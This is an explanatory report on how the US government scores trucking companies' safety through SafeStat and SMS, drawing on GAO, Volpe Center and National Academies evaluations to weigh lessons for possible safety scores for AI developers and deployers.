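# Safety scores for AI developers and deployers: lessons from the scoring of US trucking companies

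## Safety scores and their uses

A safety score is a number, grade or rank that expresses how dangerous a company's operations are, usually by comparison with other companies of its kind. The US government has scored trucking and bus companies since 1997. It also publishes quality ratings for hospitals, and for some years federal law tied penalties for schools to their students' test results. The motive is much the same each time. Outsiders cannot watch an organization at work every day, so they want a summary of its record that is good enough to act on.

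As of December 2026, no regulator appears to issue a comparable safety score for companies that build or use AI. Private report cards exist, notably the AI Safety Index, in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute gives letter grades to leading developers. At least three states also have reporting laws, but none of these laws produces a score. California already requires large developers to report serious safety incidents, and New York will from January 1, 2027, according to *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) from the news site The Paypers. Illinois will add annual independent audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

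Trucking is useful evidence for anyone who wants to build a safety score for AI companies, because its record is long and public, and outsiders have reviewed it repeatedly. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, tested the original scoring method in *Motor Carrier Safety* (2007) and its replacement in *Federal Motor Carrier Safety* (2014). The National Academies, which advise the government on science, reviewed the replacement at Congress's request in *Improving Motor Carrier Safety Measurement* (2017). GAO could compare trucking companies' scores from one period with their crashes in the next. Nobody can yet do that for AI companies because they have no official scores.

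The comparison has limits. Truck inspectors nationwide apply the same rules, and miles are, in principle, easy to count. AI has no agreed list of violations. A flaw in a widely used AI model can also reach every company that uses it on the same day, whereas bad brakes affect only one truck.

### Whom to score, and from what

An AI company can be a developer, which trains AI models, a deployer, which uses a model in a product or operation, or both. A hospital that runs a chatbot to book appointments is a deployer. Only a few developers build the most capable models, while deployers are numerous and vary enormously in size. Ranking by percentile therefore suits deployers better than these developers, because it makes very little sense for a group as small as six companies.

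Scores also differ in the evidence they are based on. An incident-based score is computed from recorded harms, failures or violations, while outsiders assign an audit-based score after examining a company's systems and practices. The trucking regulator uses both. It computes scores from roadside inspections and crash reports, and it separately rates some companies satisfactory, conditional or unsatisfactory after investigators review their records on site. Such a review can take several days, as GAO noted in 2007, so the regulator cannot do many. In fiscal year 2012, it and its state partners completed about 20,000 investigations of all kinds, in an industry of more than 531,000 active companies.

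Incident data can cover many companies cheaply, but only where enough incidents have occurred to count. An audit can find problems at a company with no recorded incidents, but it takes an expert's time and depends partly on that expert's judgment.

Most of the incidents in the trucking scores are violations, such as worn brakes or excessive driving hours, rather than crashes. The National Academies compare this with medicine, where a process measure records what a doctor did (such as screening an elderly patient for the risk of falls) and an outcome measure records what happened to the patient. Process measures give a company something specific to fix, but they are useful only if the process affects the outcome.

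### FMCSA, SafeStat and SMS

The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) regulates trucks and buses that cross state lines, along with in-state haulers of hazardous materials. Congress created it under a 1999 law to reduce crashes, injuries and deaths. The companies it oversees are called carriers, and most of them are tiny. FMCSA's *2024 Pocket Guide to Large Truck and Bus Statistics* (2025) lists 787,189 active carriers in December 2023, of which 418,526 had a single vehicle and 5,062 had more than 100. (FMCSA's *Registration Statistics* page gives a figure above two million for June 2026, but that count includes ordinary carriers that never leave their home state.) GAO found that about 270 carriers with more than 1,000 vehicles each ran about 29 percent of all the vehicles under FMCSA's oversight. Carriers also enter and leave the industry, with roughly 75,000 new applications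 a year, according to GAO.

FMCSA's predecessor agency introduced the first national scoring system, SafeStat, in 1997 to pick out carriers for on-site reviews. SafeStat combined scores in four areas (accidents, drivers, vehicles and safety management) into an overall score. The results went online in 1999, and insurers and shippers (the businesses that hire trucks to move their goods) soon began to use them in their own decisions. In 2004 FMCSA took the accident scores off the public site. According to its notice in the Federal Register (2010), the states' crash reports were incomplete and generally did not show whether the carrier could have prevented the crash. The site still drew nearly 4 million user sessions in 2009.

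Congress asked GAO to examine SafeStat after a bus fire killed 23 people. The bus company had many driver violations on file, yet SafeStat had given it a low priority for review. GAO found in 2007 that SafeStat did about 83 percent better than choosing carriers at random. But its designers had set many of its weights by expert judgment, and a standard statistical model fitted to the crash data did even better.

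FMCSA replaced SafeStat in 2010 with the Safety Measurement System (SMS), which it still uses. SMS has seven categories, called BASICs, including Unsafe Driving and Vehicle Maintenance. It counts every safety violation that inspectors record, whereas SafeStat counted only selected moving violations and violations serious enough to put a driver or vehicle out of service. SMS gives more weight to violations that FMCSA considers riskier. Within each category, FMCSA ranks a carrier against others with a similar amount of data and assigns it a percentile from 0 to 100, where 100 is the worst. A 2015 law removed freight carriers' percentiles from public view, but the carriers themselves and the police can still see them.

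### Three uses of a score

A regulator can use a safety score to choose whom to inspect, buyers and the public can use it to choose whom to deal with, and a government can use it to decide who may operate. GAO said in 2014 that how precise a score has to be depends on its purpose, and therefore on how bad the consequences are when it is wrong.

Choosing whom to inspect is the use that tolerates the most error, and it is the one FMCSA had in mind. FMCSA's *Safety Measurement System (SMS) Methodology* (2026) calls SMS a "workload prioritization tool", which helps the agency decide where to send a fixed number of investigators. If a score sends them to a well-run carrier, they lose a few days and the carrier is inconvenienced, but the investigators can see for themselves that little is wrong. A score for this purpose only has to be right about groups. If the flagged carriers as a group crash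 much more often than the rest, visiting them is better than visiting carriers at random, even if many of them are safe. SafeStat met that standard. Errors still do harm, because they use up visits that could have gone to dangerous carriers.

Buyers need more than this because they are choosing between particular companies. GAO found that the Department of Defense had written SMS scores into its criteria for hiring carriers of hazardous munitions. FMCSA had released a phone app, SaferBus, that showed the scores to people choosing a bus company. Insurers and freight brokers used them too. There is a good argument for allowing these uses, because a carrier that stands to lose customers or pay higher premiums has a reason to improve. But a shipper who sees a bad percentile hires someone else, and the carrier loses the business without anyone having looked at its trucks. A published score therefore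 has to be about right for each company listed, or come with a plain indication of how uncertain it is.

Other agencies have rules for measures based on few cases. The National Academies report that Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older people, will calculate a hospital measure from a single case but publishes it only when there are at least 25, and includes a margin of error. GAO noted that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention withholds or qualifies disease rates based on fewer than 16 cases. FMCSA published its percentiles without a margin of error.

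Deciding who may operate is the most demanding use of a safety score, because a mistake can close a sound business or leave a dangerous one on the road with the government's approval. FMCSA has kept this decision somewhat separate from its scores. In 2014, it could declare a carrier unfit only after an on-site investigation. In fiscal year 2012, it sent 24,126 warning letters based on SMS scores alone, but it ordered 855 carriers off the road because investigators had rated them unsatisfactory.

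In January 2016, FMCSA proposed a new way to judge carriers' fitness that would draw on the same roadside data as SMS. GAO had already warned that too little data could misrepresent a carrier's safety. FMCSA later dropped the plan in a notice titled *Carrier Safety Fitness Determination*, and according to GAO, by 2020 it had no intention of using the scores to judge fitness.

In practice, a score designed for one use gets put to others. FMCSA's website carried a disclaimer against drawing conclusions about a carrier's safety from its SMS score, but the Pentagon, insurers and brokers used the scores anyway. Anyone who designs a score for AI companies should probably expect outsiders who can see it to use it in procurement rules and insurance quotes, even if it was meant to help a regulator plan its visits. The score will have to be accurate enough for those uses.

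### Judging whether a score is any good

Exposure is the amount of activity in which something could go wrong, and it is the denominator of any fair rate. Ten crashes in a year would be a terrible record for a carrier with five trucks but an excellent one for a carrier with 5,000. For most categories, FMCSA measures exposure by the number of inspections. For unsafe driving and crashes, it uses the number of vehicles, adjusted for mileage if the carrier has reported any. More than half of the carriers in GAO's data had not. An AI deployer's exposure might be the number of sessions its customers have with a chatbot. As GAO pointed out, dividing by exposure hides the fact that a very large carrier with an average crash rate still causes far more crashes than a small one with a bad rate.

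Reliability is the degree to which a score would stay the same if someone measured an unchanged company again. One extra violation moves the rate of a carrier with five inspections 20 times as far as it moves the rate of a carrier with 100. According to GAO's appendix, if a carrier's true rate is λ violations per inspection, violations occur at random, and inspectors have checked it t times, the typical error in its measured rate is √(λ/t). For a carrier that averages one violation every two inspections, the measured rate is 0.5 give or take 0.32 after five inspections, and give or take 0.07 after 100. Halving the error takes four times as many inspections, which a company with one truck may never accumulate.

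Crashes are even rarer. The National Academies calculated that a truck driving 150,000 miles a year would go 23 years, on average, between crashes that injure someone. A truck twice as dangerous would average 11.5 years. SMS uses two years of data, and in any two years the more dangerous truck has about an 84 percent chance of having no injury crash, compared with 92 percent for the ordinary truck. A clean crash record is therefore almost no evidence that an owner who drives a single truck is safe. This is the main reason FMCSA relies so heavily on violations, and why it sets a data sufficiency standard, a minimum amount of data that a carrier must have before it receives a score. The National Academies found that only about 200,000 of roughly 550,000 active carriers had enough data for a percentile in 2017.

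Predictive validity is how well a score forecasts the harm it is meant to warn of. The trucking scores are predictively valid if carriers with bad percentiles this year later crash more often per mile than carriers with good ones. A score can be reliable without being valid. GAO gives the example of maintenance violations, which reflect the state of a carrier's trucks but also how hard the local police look for faults. A carrier could get a consistently bad score just by working in a state with strict inspections.

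Gaming a score means improving it without improving the safety it is supposed to measure. Carriers report their own fleet size and mileage to FMCSA, so a carrier that overstates its mileage can lower its calculated crash rate without driving more carefully.

A score is contestable if its subject can see the underlying records, challenge them before an independent reviewer and have the score recalculated. For instance, if a police officer enters the wrong carrier's number on a crash report, the wrongly named carrier should be able to find the entry, have someone other than the officer rule on it, and get its percentile corrected. Access to its own file is not always enough, because a carrier's percentile also depends on how the others in its group have done. Its rank can get worse in a month when its own record has hardly changed. The National Academies noted that carriers could not easily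 work out their own standing from day to day, and suggested that FMCSA look into an app that would explain why a percentile had moved.

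## How the US government scores trucking companies

Each month, FMCSA calculates two numbers for a carrier in each of the seven BASICs where the carrier has enough data. The first, the measure, is the carrier's weighted total of recent violations or crashes divided by its exposure. The second, the percentile, ranks that measure against those of similar carriers. A carrier gets an alert if its percentile reaches a set threshold or if investigators find certain serious violations when they examine its records. The rules below come from version 3.21 of SMS, which FMCSA began using in May 2026 and documented in June.

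### The records and the categories

Most of the data come from roadside inspections, in which a certified inspector, usually a state or local police officer, checks a truck, its driver or both. The data include 3.5 million inspections and 100,000 crash reports a year, according to FMCSA's *Help Center*. A violation counts against the company the driver was working for that day, even if the inspector doesn't write a ticket. FMCSA says that firing the driver does not remove the violation.

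States supply reports of crashes in which someone dies, someone needs immediate treatment at a medical facility, or a damaged vehicle has to be towed away. Carriers report their own fleet size and mileage on a registration form, which they must update every two years. FMCSA has paused enforcement of updates due on or after June 1, 2026, while it stabilizes a new registration system, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *FMCSA Pauses Biennial-Update Enforcement Amid Motus Transition* (2026). FMCSA copies all these records on the third or last Friday of the month and needs about ten business days to check them before it posts new results, according to its own summary. It stops counting inspections and crashes after 24 months.

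The table shows what each BASIC covers, what FMCSA divides by, how much data a carrier needs before it gets a percentile, and which percentile triggers an alert.

| BASIC | Examples | Exposure | Minimum for a percentile | Threshold: general / hazardous materials / passenger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe Driving | Speeding, texting | Vehicles, adjusted for mileage | 3 inspections with violations | 65 / 60 / 50 |
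| Crash Indicator | Crashes reported by states | Vehicles, adjusted for mileage | 2 crashes | 65 / 60 / 50 |
| Hours-of-Service Compliance | Driving too long, incomplete logs | Driver inspections | 3 inspections with violations | 65 / 60 / 50 |
| Vehicle Maintenance | Bad brakes, loose loads | Vehicle inspections | 5 inspections with violations | 80 / 75 / 65 |
| Controlled Substances/Alcohol | Drug use, possession of alcohol | Driver inspections | 1 inspection with violations | 80 / 75 / 65 |
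| Hazardous Materials Compliance | Leaking or unmarked containers | Inspections of vehicles carrying such materials | 5 inspections with violations | 80 / 80 / 80 |
| Driver Fitness | No valid license or medical clearance | Driver inspections | 5 inspections with violations | 80 / 75 / 65 |

A carrier also generally loses its percentile if all its violations or crashes are more than a year old. But in the four categories that measure exposure by the number of inspections and require three or five inspections with violations, it keeps its percentile if its latest inspection found a violation, however old that inspection is.

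Until December 2012, SMS had a separate category for cargo. Carriers that hauled open trailers, such as flatbeds, got very high percentiles in it because inspectors can see a badly secured load more easily on a flatbed. FMCSA dealt with this bias by moving load violations into Vehicle Maintenance. In the same revision, it stopped counting speeding violations of 5 mph or less over the limit, since the rules require a truck's speedometer to be accurate only to within 5 mph. The list now has more than 2,000 violations, and version 3.21 alone added 19. A list of violations for AI companies would probably need continual revision too.

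### From violations to a measure

FMCSA gives each violation a severity weight from 1 to 10. In the Unsafe Driving category, unlawful parking on the roadway gets a 1, following too closely a 5, and reckless driving or texting a 10. To set the weights, experts first grouped similar violations, since many are too rare to analyze on their own. Analysts then fitted a statistical model to several years of drivers' records to measure how strongly each group was associated with crashes. Finally, enforcement officials adjusted the results for the likely severity of the crashes. The weights therefore depend partly on judgment, as they did in SafeStat, but this time officials started from statistical results. Weights are comparable only within a category, so a 5 for tailgating and a 5 for a vehicle defect do not indicate the same level of danger.

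In four of the categories, a violation that puts the driver or vehicle out of service gets 2 extra points. To limit the effect of any one inspection, FMCSA counts each type of violation only once, however many instances the inspector finds, and caps the inspection's total severity at 30 per category. A driver caught texting, driving recklessly, tailgating and speeding by 20 mph would get 35 points, which FMCSA would reduce to 30.

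Crashes have a much coarser scale. A crash that only requires a tow counts 1 and one that injures or kills somebody counts 2, with 1 more if hazardous materials escape. A fatal crash therefore weighs no more than one that sends a driver to the emergency room. (FMCSA leaves out a crash if it has reviewed the case and decided that the carrier could not have prevented it.)

FMCSA then multiplies by a time weight, which is 3 for the past six months, 2 for the six months before that, and 1 for the year before that. For Unsafe Driving, the whole calculation is:

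measure = sum of (severity weight × time weight) ÷ (average vehicles × utilization factor)

Average vehicles is the mean of the carrier's fleet size now, six months ago and 18 months ago. A company that had two trucks 18 months ago, five trucks six months ago and eight trucks now counts as having five.

The utilization factor gives carriers credit for driving more miles per vehicle. If at least 70 percent of a carrier's vehicles are tractors (the trucks that pull trailers) or motor coaches, its factor is 1 up to 80,000 miles per vehicle a year and then rises steadily to 1.6 at 160,000. For other fleets, it rises from 1 at 20,000 miles to 3 at 60,000. FMCSA added the factor in August 2010, after finding that adjusting for fleet size alone flagged too many carriers with heavily used trucks, while adjusting for mileage alone flagged too many with lightly used ones. A carrier with no recent mileage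 on file gets a factor of 1, and so does one that reports more than 200,000 miles per vehicle, presumably because FMCSA doubts the figure. As a result, a tractor fleet's measure rises by 60 percent if its reported average goes from 200,000 miles to 200,001.

FMCSA divides violations for faulty brakes by the number of inspections, but it does not do the same for unsafe driving violations, because speeding is often the reason an officer stops a truck. Most inspections that began this way would include a violation, so the rate would depend heavily on why officers stop trucks.

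The choice of denominator also affects whether a carrier benefits from clean inspections. In the categories that divide by inspections, each clean inspection adds to the denominator and so improves the measure, but it has no effect on the carrier's Unsafe Driving measure.

### A worked example

Suppose a carrier has five trucks and a utilization factor of 1. In the past six months, officers have inspected its trucks three times and recorded a driver following too closely each time. Each violation is worth 5 × 3 = 15 points, so the total is 45 and the measure is 45 ÷ 5 = 9. Three inspections with violations is the minimum for a carrier to receive a percentile. One more such violation would raise the measure by a third, to 60 ÷ 5 = 12.

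A carrier with 100 trucks and 60 of these violations, each from a separate inspection, also has a measure of 900 ÷ 100 = 9. One more violation would raise the measure to 915 ÷ 100 = 9.15, an increase of less than 2 percent.

The measure also falls as violations age. If the five-truck carrier has no new violations, its measure falls to 6 once all three violations are more than six months old, and to 3 once they are more than a year old. At that point the carrier also loses its percentile, because it has no violation from the past 12 months. This is partly sensible, since six months without a violation is some evidence of better driving. But the measure would fall just the same if the carrier had not been inspected in that time.

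### From a measure to a percentile

A rate from three inspections is less reliable than a rate from sixty. FMCSA accounts for this by ranking carriers only against others with a similar amount of data, in what it calls safety event groups, and leaves the measure itself unchanged. For Unsafe Driving, it separates tractor and coach fleets from the rest, then sorts each set into five groups by the number of inspections with a violation. The groups for tractor and coach fleets are 3 to 8 such inspections, 9 to 21, 22 to 57, 58 to 149, and 150 or more. If both carriers in the example run tractors, the small one is in the first group and the large one is in the fourth. FMCSA never ranks them against each other, so their identical measures of 9 could give them quite different percentiles.

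The Unsafe Driving ranking includes only carriers that had at least three inspections with violations in two years. A carrier at the 50th percentile is therefore in the middle of a group with repeated violations, and may well be worse than the typical trucking company.

A carrier can also cross a threshold because others in its group improve. If 60 carriers in a group of 101 have a lower measure than yours and 40 have a higher one, you are at the 60th percentile. If five of the 40 then improve enough to pass you, you move to the 65th, which is high enough for an alert, although your drivers have done nothing differently. Even a carrier that is improving can end up at a worse percentile if its peers improve faster.

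This is reasonable for a regulator with a fixed number of investigators. The National Academies describe SMS as a search for carriers that break the rules more than their peers do, and there will always be some of those to visit. But a percentile cannot show whether the industry as a whole is getting safer. If the measure of every carrier in a group doubled, their percentiles would not change. (FMCSA's website also charts each carrier's own measure over time, and that measure does not depend on other carriers.) The same limitation would be serious in a score for AI deployers, many of which rely on the same few models. If a faulty update to one widely used model doubled the failure rate of every company in a group, their percentiles would stay the same.

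A clean inspection can worsen a carrier's percentile by moving the carrier into a different group. Suppose a carrier has had ten driver inspections in the past six months, and three of them each found an hours-of-service violation of severity 7. FMCSA gives each of these inspections a time weight of 3, so the carrier's measure is (3 × 7 × 3) ÷ (10 × 3) = 63 ÷ 30 = 2.1. An eleventh inspection finds no violations, and the measure improves to 63 ÷ 33 = 1.9. But the first group in this category ends at ten inspections, so FMCSA now ranks the carrier against companies with 11 to 20. If those companies tend to have lower measures, the carrier's percentile gets worse even though its measure improved.

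FMCSA acknowledges in *Approved Changes to the SMS Methodology* that the groups cause large swings in percentiles for "non-safety related reasons". In the Federal Register (2024), it announced a redesign that would replace them with a ranking by the exact number of inspections or crashes, but the June 2026 document still uses the groups.

Mistakes in other companies' data can also affect a carrier's rank. Since July 2025, FMCSA has excluded any carrier with an Unsafe Driving measure of 250 or more from the ranking and assigned it a percentile of 100. FMCSA says this is to stop carriers with erroneous data from biasing other carriers' ranks. A measure that high is unlikely to be genuine, since the five-truck carrier would need 84 tailgating violations in six months to reach it. But a wrong fleet size could easily produce one. If the 100-truck carrier had three trucks on file, its measure would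 be 300.

A false measure at the top of a group makes the carriers below it look safer. Suppose that 65 of the 101 carriers in a group have a lower measure than yours, which puts you at the 65th percentile and gives you an alert. If ten carriers with absurdly high measures are added, you drop to the 59th percentile and lose the alert. The new rule prevents this only when the errors are large enough to be absurd. If the 100-truck carrier had 50 trucks on file, its measure would be 18, and it would stay in the ranking.

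### Alerts from percentiles and from investigations

FMCSA sets lower thresholds for categories it has found to be more strongly linked to crashes, so a general freight carrier gets an alert at 65 for Unsafe Driving but at 80 for Vehicle Maintenance. Bus companies and most carriers of hazardous materials face lower thresholds in nearly every category, since their crashes tend to do more harm. An alert can lead to a warning letter, closer monitoring or an investigation. It does not change a carrier's official safety rating, and FMCSA notes that a company can hold a satisfactory rating while exceeding a threshold.

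A carrier can also get an alert, even if its percentile is low or it has no percentile, if an investigation in the past 12 months found what FMCSA calls an acute or critical violation. An acute violation, such as using a driver who the company knows has tested positive for drugs, is so severe that one instance is enough. A critical violation, such as falsifying driving logs, is a pattern that points to a failure of management. To count as a pattern, the violation must turn up more than once and in at least 10 percent of the records the investigator checks. Two false logs out of 20 would qualify, but one out of 10 or two out of 30 would not.

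In this part of SMS, an investigator audits how the company is run against a fixed standard, so the result does not depend on how other carriers perform or how many inspections the company has had. FMCSA also has an eighth category, the Insurance/Other Indicator, which covers failures such as operating without enough insurance. It has no percentile and is based entirely on investigations. A similar rule could work for AI developers, even in an industry of six companies, because it does not need a peer group.

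Alerts from investigations are slow to clear. According to FMCSA, an alert stays for 12 months even if the carrier reports that it has fixed the problem. These alerts also go only to investigated companies, and FMCSA relies largely on the percentiles to decide which companies to investigate. A carrier with falsified logs and few roadside inspections may never get either kind of alert.

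## Whether the trucking scores predict crashes

As a group, carriers with bad percentiles crash more often than carriers with good ones. For a single small company, though, the percentile is a poor predictor of crashes. GAO and FMCSA have disagreed since 2014 about how much this matters, although their figures differ less than their conclusions do.

### GAO's test

For its 2014 report, GAO rebuilt the version of SMS then in use and used it to score 314,757 US carriers that were active between December 2007 and June 2011. It based the scores on the first two years of data, then counted 120,334 crashes among those carriers over the next 18 months.

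GAO first checked whether carriers that broke a given regulation more often were also more likely to crash. Of the 754 regulations GAO examined, fewer than 1 percent of carriers had violated 593 of them, which was too few to test. It put the remaining 160 or so into 24 versions of a statistical model. Some versions predicted whether a carrier would crash at all and others predicted its crash rate, and some left out small fleets. Thirteen violations had a significant link to crashes in at least half of the versions. Only two, speeding and failing to wear a seat belt, had one in all 24. (A seat belt does not prevent a crash, so this violation is presumably a sign of a careless driver or company.)

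This means that nobody can check most of FMCSA's severity weights against the later crashes of individual carriers. The other 593 rules may still matter to safety, because a rare violation could be very dangerous and two years of records would not show it.

GAO also fitted a simple model that left out violations and used only the carrier's size, its type of trucks and whether it had crashed in the first two years. Given one carrier that later crashed and one that did not, this model assigned the higher risk to the one that crashed about 75 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. Adding all the usable violation rates raised the figure to 77 percent. Among carriers with more than 20 vehicles, it rose from 78 to 82 percent. Violations therefore add only a little information beyond a carrier's size and past crashes. GAO chose the weights that best fitted the data, so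 FMCSA's fixed weights would probably do no better.

### Scores built on three inspections

The measures that FMCSA ranks vary much more among carriers with little data. GAO calculated the range that covers all but the most extreme 2 percent of carriers. In the Hours-of-Service category, it found:

| Inspections | Range of the measure | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.2 to 11.1 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 0.1 to 6.8 | 1.7 |
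| 20 | 0 to 5.5 | 1.5 |
| 101 to 500 | 0 to 3.4 | 1.2 |
| More than 10,000 | 0.1 to 1.5 | 0.8 |

Some of this spread is real, since a company with one driver can be much better or worse than any company with thousands, and the rest is chance. GAO judged that the rates become reasonably precise at around 10 to 20 observations, more than FMCSA requires in most categories.

FMCSA's peer groups are meant to deal with this problem, but GAO found that they did not work very well. Among carriers with an Hours-of-Service percentile, 91 percent of those with three or four inspections were over the threshold for an alert, compared with 53 percent of those with nine or ten and 32 percent of those with more than 2,000. At 11 inspections, where the next group starts, the share jumped back up to 64 percent. (So many carriers could be over the 65th percentile because FMCSA ranked a larger set, then withheld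 the percentiles of carriers with fewer than three inspections with violations.)

The minimum causes much of this. A carrier with only three or four inspections can get a percentile only if inspectors found violations in at least three of them, so every carrier that small with a percentile has a very high violation rate. The effect was even stronger for Unsafe Driving, which divides by the number of vehicles. About 96 percent of one-vehicle carriers with a percentile were over the threshold, compared with 30 percent of carriers with ten vehicles and 11 percent of those with 101 to 500. A one-truck company with two bad inspections had no percentile, but a third, however minor the violation, would almost certainly give it an alert.

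FMCSA answered that a small carrier that collects three violations despite being on the road so little has shown that it takes risks. The crash figures below give this some support. But the score flags 96 percent of the one-truck companies it covers, so it can't help an investigator choose among them.

### What a stricter minimum would change

GAO then tried an alternative, which it offered as an illustration rather than a finished design. It limited scores to carriers with at least 20 relevant inspections or 20 vehicles, depending on the category, and scored all of them, including those with no violations. It also dropped FMCSA's peer groups and mileage adjustment.

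GAO's comparison centers on carriers that FMCSA classed as "high risk". A carrier qualified if it was over the threshold in four categories, or if it reached the 85th percentile in Unsafe Driving, Hours-of-Service or crashes and was over the threshold in one other category.

| | FMCSA's method | GAO's alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Carriers with at least one score | 89,212 | 44,008 |
| Share of later crashes that involved scored carriers | 85.9% | 78.2% |
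| High-risk carriers | 7,201 | 6,007 |
| Share of high-risk carriers that later crashed | 39.0% | 67.1% |
| Later crashes of high-risk carriers | 12,624 | 22,961 |
| Crashes per 100 vehicles of high-risk carriers | 8.38 | 8.25 |

The number of scored carriers would fall by about 45,000, or half. But the high-risk label would be more accurate, since two thirds of the carriers given it would go on to crash instead of two fifths. GAO emphasized this result and noted that FMCSA's method could lead it to investigate more than 4,000 carriers that had no crash.

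The last row of the table weakens that argument, because GAO's high-risk carriers had no more crashes per vehicle than FMCSA's. Dividing crashes by crash rates gives an average fleet of about 46 vehicles on GAO's list and 21 on FMCSA's, and a bigger fleet is more likely to have at least one crash even if its drivers are equally good. A list of the largest carriers would do better on this test than either score. According to GAO's own figures, the 271 carriers with more than 1,000 vehicles had 26,091 crashes, which is more than the carriers on either high-risk list. Testing a score for AI deployers this way would have the same problem, because a list of the busiest chatbots would "predict" most of the incidents.

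Fleet size does matter for deciding where to send investigators, as GAO noted. Carriers on GAO's list later had an average of 3.8 crashes each, against 1.8 for those on FMCSA's list. If a visit costs the same and prevents the same share of crashes at any carrier, visiting the carriers on GAO's list would prevent about twice as many crashes. That is a reason to consider fleet size when choosing which carriers to visit, which FMCSA could do without taking away any carrier's score.

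The gap in crash rates between flagged carriers and the rest is better evidence for GAO's alternative. Carriers over the Unsafe Driving threshold crashed twice as often per vehicle as scored carriers under it when FMCSA's method was used, and 3.5 times as often when GAO's was used. Most of the difference came from the carriers under the threshold, which had 3.6 crashes per 100 vehicles under FMCSA's method and 1.8 under GAO's, at least partly because GAO's method also scored carriers with clean records. In the Hours-of-Service category, the ratio rose only from 1.8 to 2.0. The stricter minimum probably improved the ranking, but by less than the increase from 39 to 67 percent suggests.

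### FMCSA's evidence

The Volpe Center, a research arm of the Department of Transportation, published FMCSA's own test a few days before GAO's report. *The Carrier Safety Measurement System (CSMS) Effectiveness Test* (2014) also scored carriers on old data and then counted their crashes over 18 months. Of 278,318 carriers, SMS would have flagged 43,042 in at least one category. The flagged carriers had 4.82 crashes per 100 vehicles, 79 percent more than the 2.69 for the others. The rate also rose with the number of categories flagged, from 4.26 for one category to 7.17 for five or more.

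The Department of Transportation soon misreported the 79 percent figure. It announced that 79 percent of the flagged carriers had higher future crash rates than those SMS would not have flagged, and FleetOwner's *Volpe cites “solid evidence” of SMS effectiveness* repeated the mistake. In fact, most of the flagged carriers had no crash.

The categories differ a lot in how well they predict crashes. The table gives crashes per 100 vehicles; the average for all carriers in Volpe's test was 3.43.

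| BASIC | GAO: over threshold | GAO: scored, under threshold | Volpe: flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe Driving | 7.13 | 3.55 | 6.62 |
| Crash Indicator | 7.19 | 3.21 | 6.34 |
| Hours-of-Service Compliance | 6.63 | 3.62 | 6.26 |
| Vehicle Maintenance | 5.56 | 3.64 | 5.65 |
| Hazardous Materials Compliance | 5.47 | 3.46 | 4.49 |
| Controlled Substances/Alcohol | 3.24 | 5.21 | 4.61 |
| Driver Fitness | 2.87 | 3.94 | 3.11 |

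GAO and Volpe agree that four categories predict crashes reasonably well and that Driver Fitness does not. Carriers with bad Driver Fitness percentiles crashed less than average. The category includes violations such as failing to carry a medical certificate, which may reflect a company's paperwork more than its driving. Volpe did find a link between Driver Fitness percentiles and crashes among for-hire carriers that mostly run tractors or motor coaches. For Controlled Substances/Alcohol, GAO and Volpe got opposite results, but GAO's result rests on only 571 flagged carriers and 133 crashes.

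Two earlier studies reached similar results, according to GAO's summary. The University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute, which evaluated the pilot program for FMCSA in 2011, found that carriers over the threshold for Unsafe Driving or Vehicle Maintenance had 1.1 to 1.8 times the crash rate of other carriers. In 2012, the American Transportation Research Institute found ratios of 1.3 to 1.7 for those two categories as well as for Hours-of-Service and Controlled Substances/Alcohol. In both studies, carriers over the threshold for Driver Fitness had lower crash rates than other carriers.

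FMCSA also argued against the stricter minimum itself. Its April 2014 rebuttal compared the crash rates of the carriers it flagged with those of the carriers flagged under GAO's approach, and FMCSA's had higher rates in four of the seven categories. FMCSA's *Limitations and Uses of Safety Measurement System Data* (2015) gave Congress the results of raising the minimum in Volpe's test. With the existing minimum of three or five inspections, and leaving out the Crash Indicator, SMS flagged 40,669 carriers, which had 4.75 crashes per 100 vehicles. A minimum of 10 inspections flagged 22,149 carriers with a rate of 4.80, and a minimum of 20 flagged 12,871 with a rate of 4.76. Raising the minimum to 20 therefore removed more than two thirds of the carriers from the list, but the crash rate of those that remained was almost the same.

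This is a strong reply as far as investigators are concerned. About 90 percent of carriers would never meet GAO's standard, and FMCSA gave the example of a company where inspectors had caught drivers texting in eight out of ten inspections. Under GAO's rule, the agency would have to wait for ten more inspections before scoring the company. FMCSA also called it "incorrect and irresponsible" to assume that a carrier with no crash in a limited period poses no risk, and it was right, because crashes are rare.

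### Why a good group score can be a poor company score

Volpe's results for the smallest fleets show that a flagged group can have a high crash rate even though most of its carriers have no crash. SMS flagged 24,647 carriers with five or fewer vehicles, and their crash rate per vehicle was 137 percent higher than that of small carriers it did not flag. This was the biggest gap for any fleet size except 6 to 15 vehicles. But the flagged carriers had 4,336 crashes in 18 months, so at least 82 percent of them had none. Among the small carriers that SMS did not flag, at least 94 percent had none.

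An insurer could expect about 176 crashes among 1,000 flagged companies, compared with 61 among 1,000 others, and should take that difference into account. But for someone deciding about a single company, the prediction is the same with or without the score: it will probably not crash. The unflagged companies also had 72 percent of all crashes in this size range, because there are so many more of them.

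Averages hide this uncertainty, because pooling thousands of carriers cancels out each one's luck. GAO therefore gave more weight to two studies, one by Wells Fargo's securities arm and one by James Gimpel of the University of Maryland, that measured how far off the predictions were for individual carriers. In most of their tests, the scores accounted for between almost none and 7 percent of the variation in crash rates. Small fleets don't fully explain this, because Wells Fargo looked at 4,600 carriers with at least 25 vehicles and 50 inspections each and still found that Unsafe Driving scores were only weakly linked to crash rates, and that worse Hours-of-Service scores went with lower crash rates.

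FMCSA did not really dispute this. It told Congress that predicting the crash rate of individual carriers "is not the goal of the system", and that it uses SMS to find carriers that behave like those that crash. The National Academies were sympathetic, describing SMS as an attempt to prevent crashes rather than predict them, an approach they said was common in other transportation industries.

SMS is therefore precise enough for FMCSA to choose which companies to visit, but not for a shipper to choose between two small companies. Yet FMCSA told Congress in the same document that publishing the data helped people make informed business decisions.

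### Shrinkage

There is a standard way to stop small companies from getting extreme scores by luck, and it does not require leaving them out. Shrinkage pulls each company's rate towards the average for its group, and pulls harder when the company has less data. The formula is:

adjusted rate = (a + events) ÷ (b + exposure)

The constants a and b are the same for every company in the group. They have the same effect as adding a events and b units of exposure to each company's record, so a company with no data gets the group average, a ÷ b.

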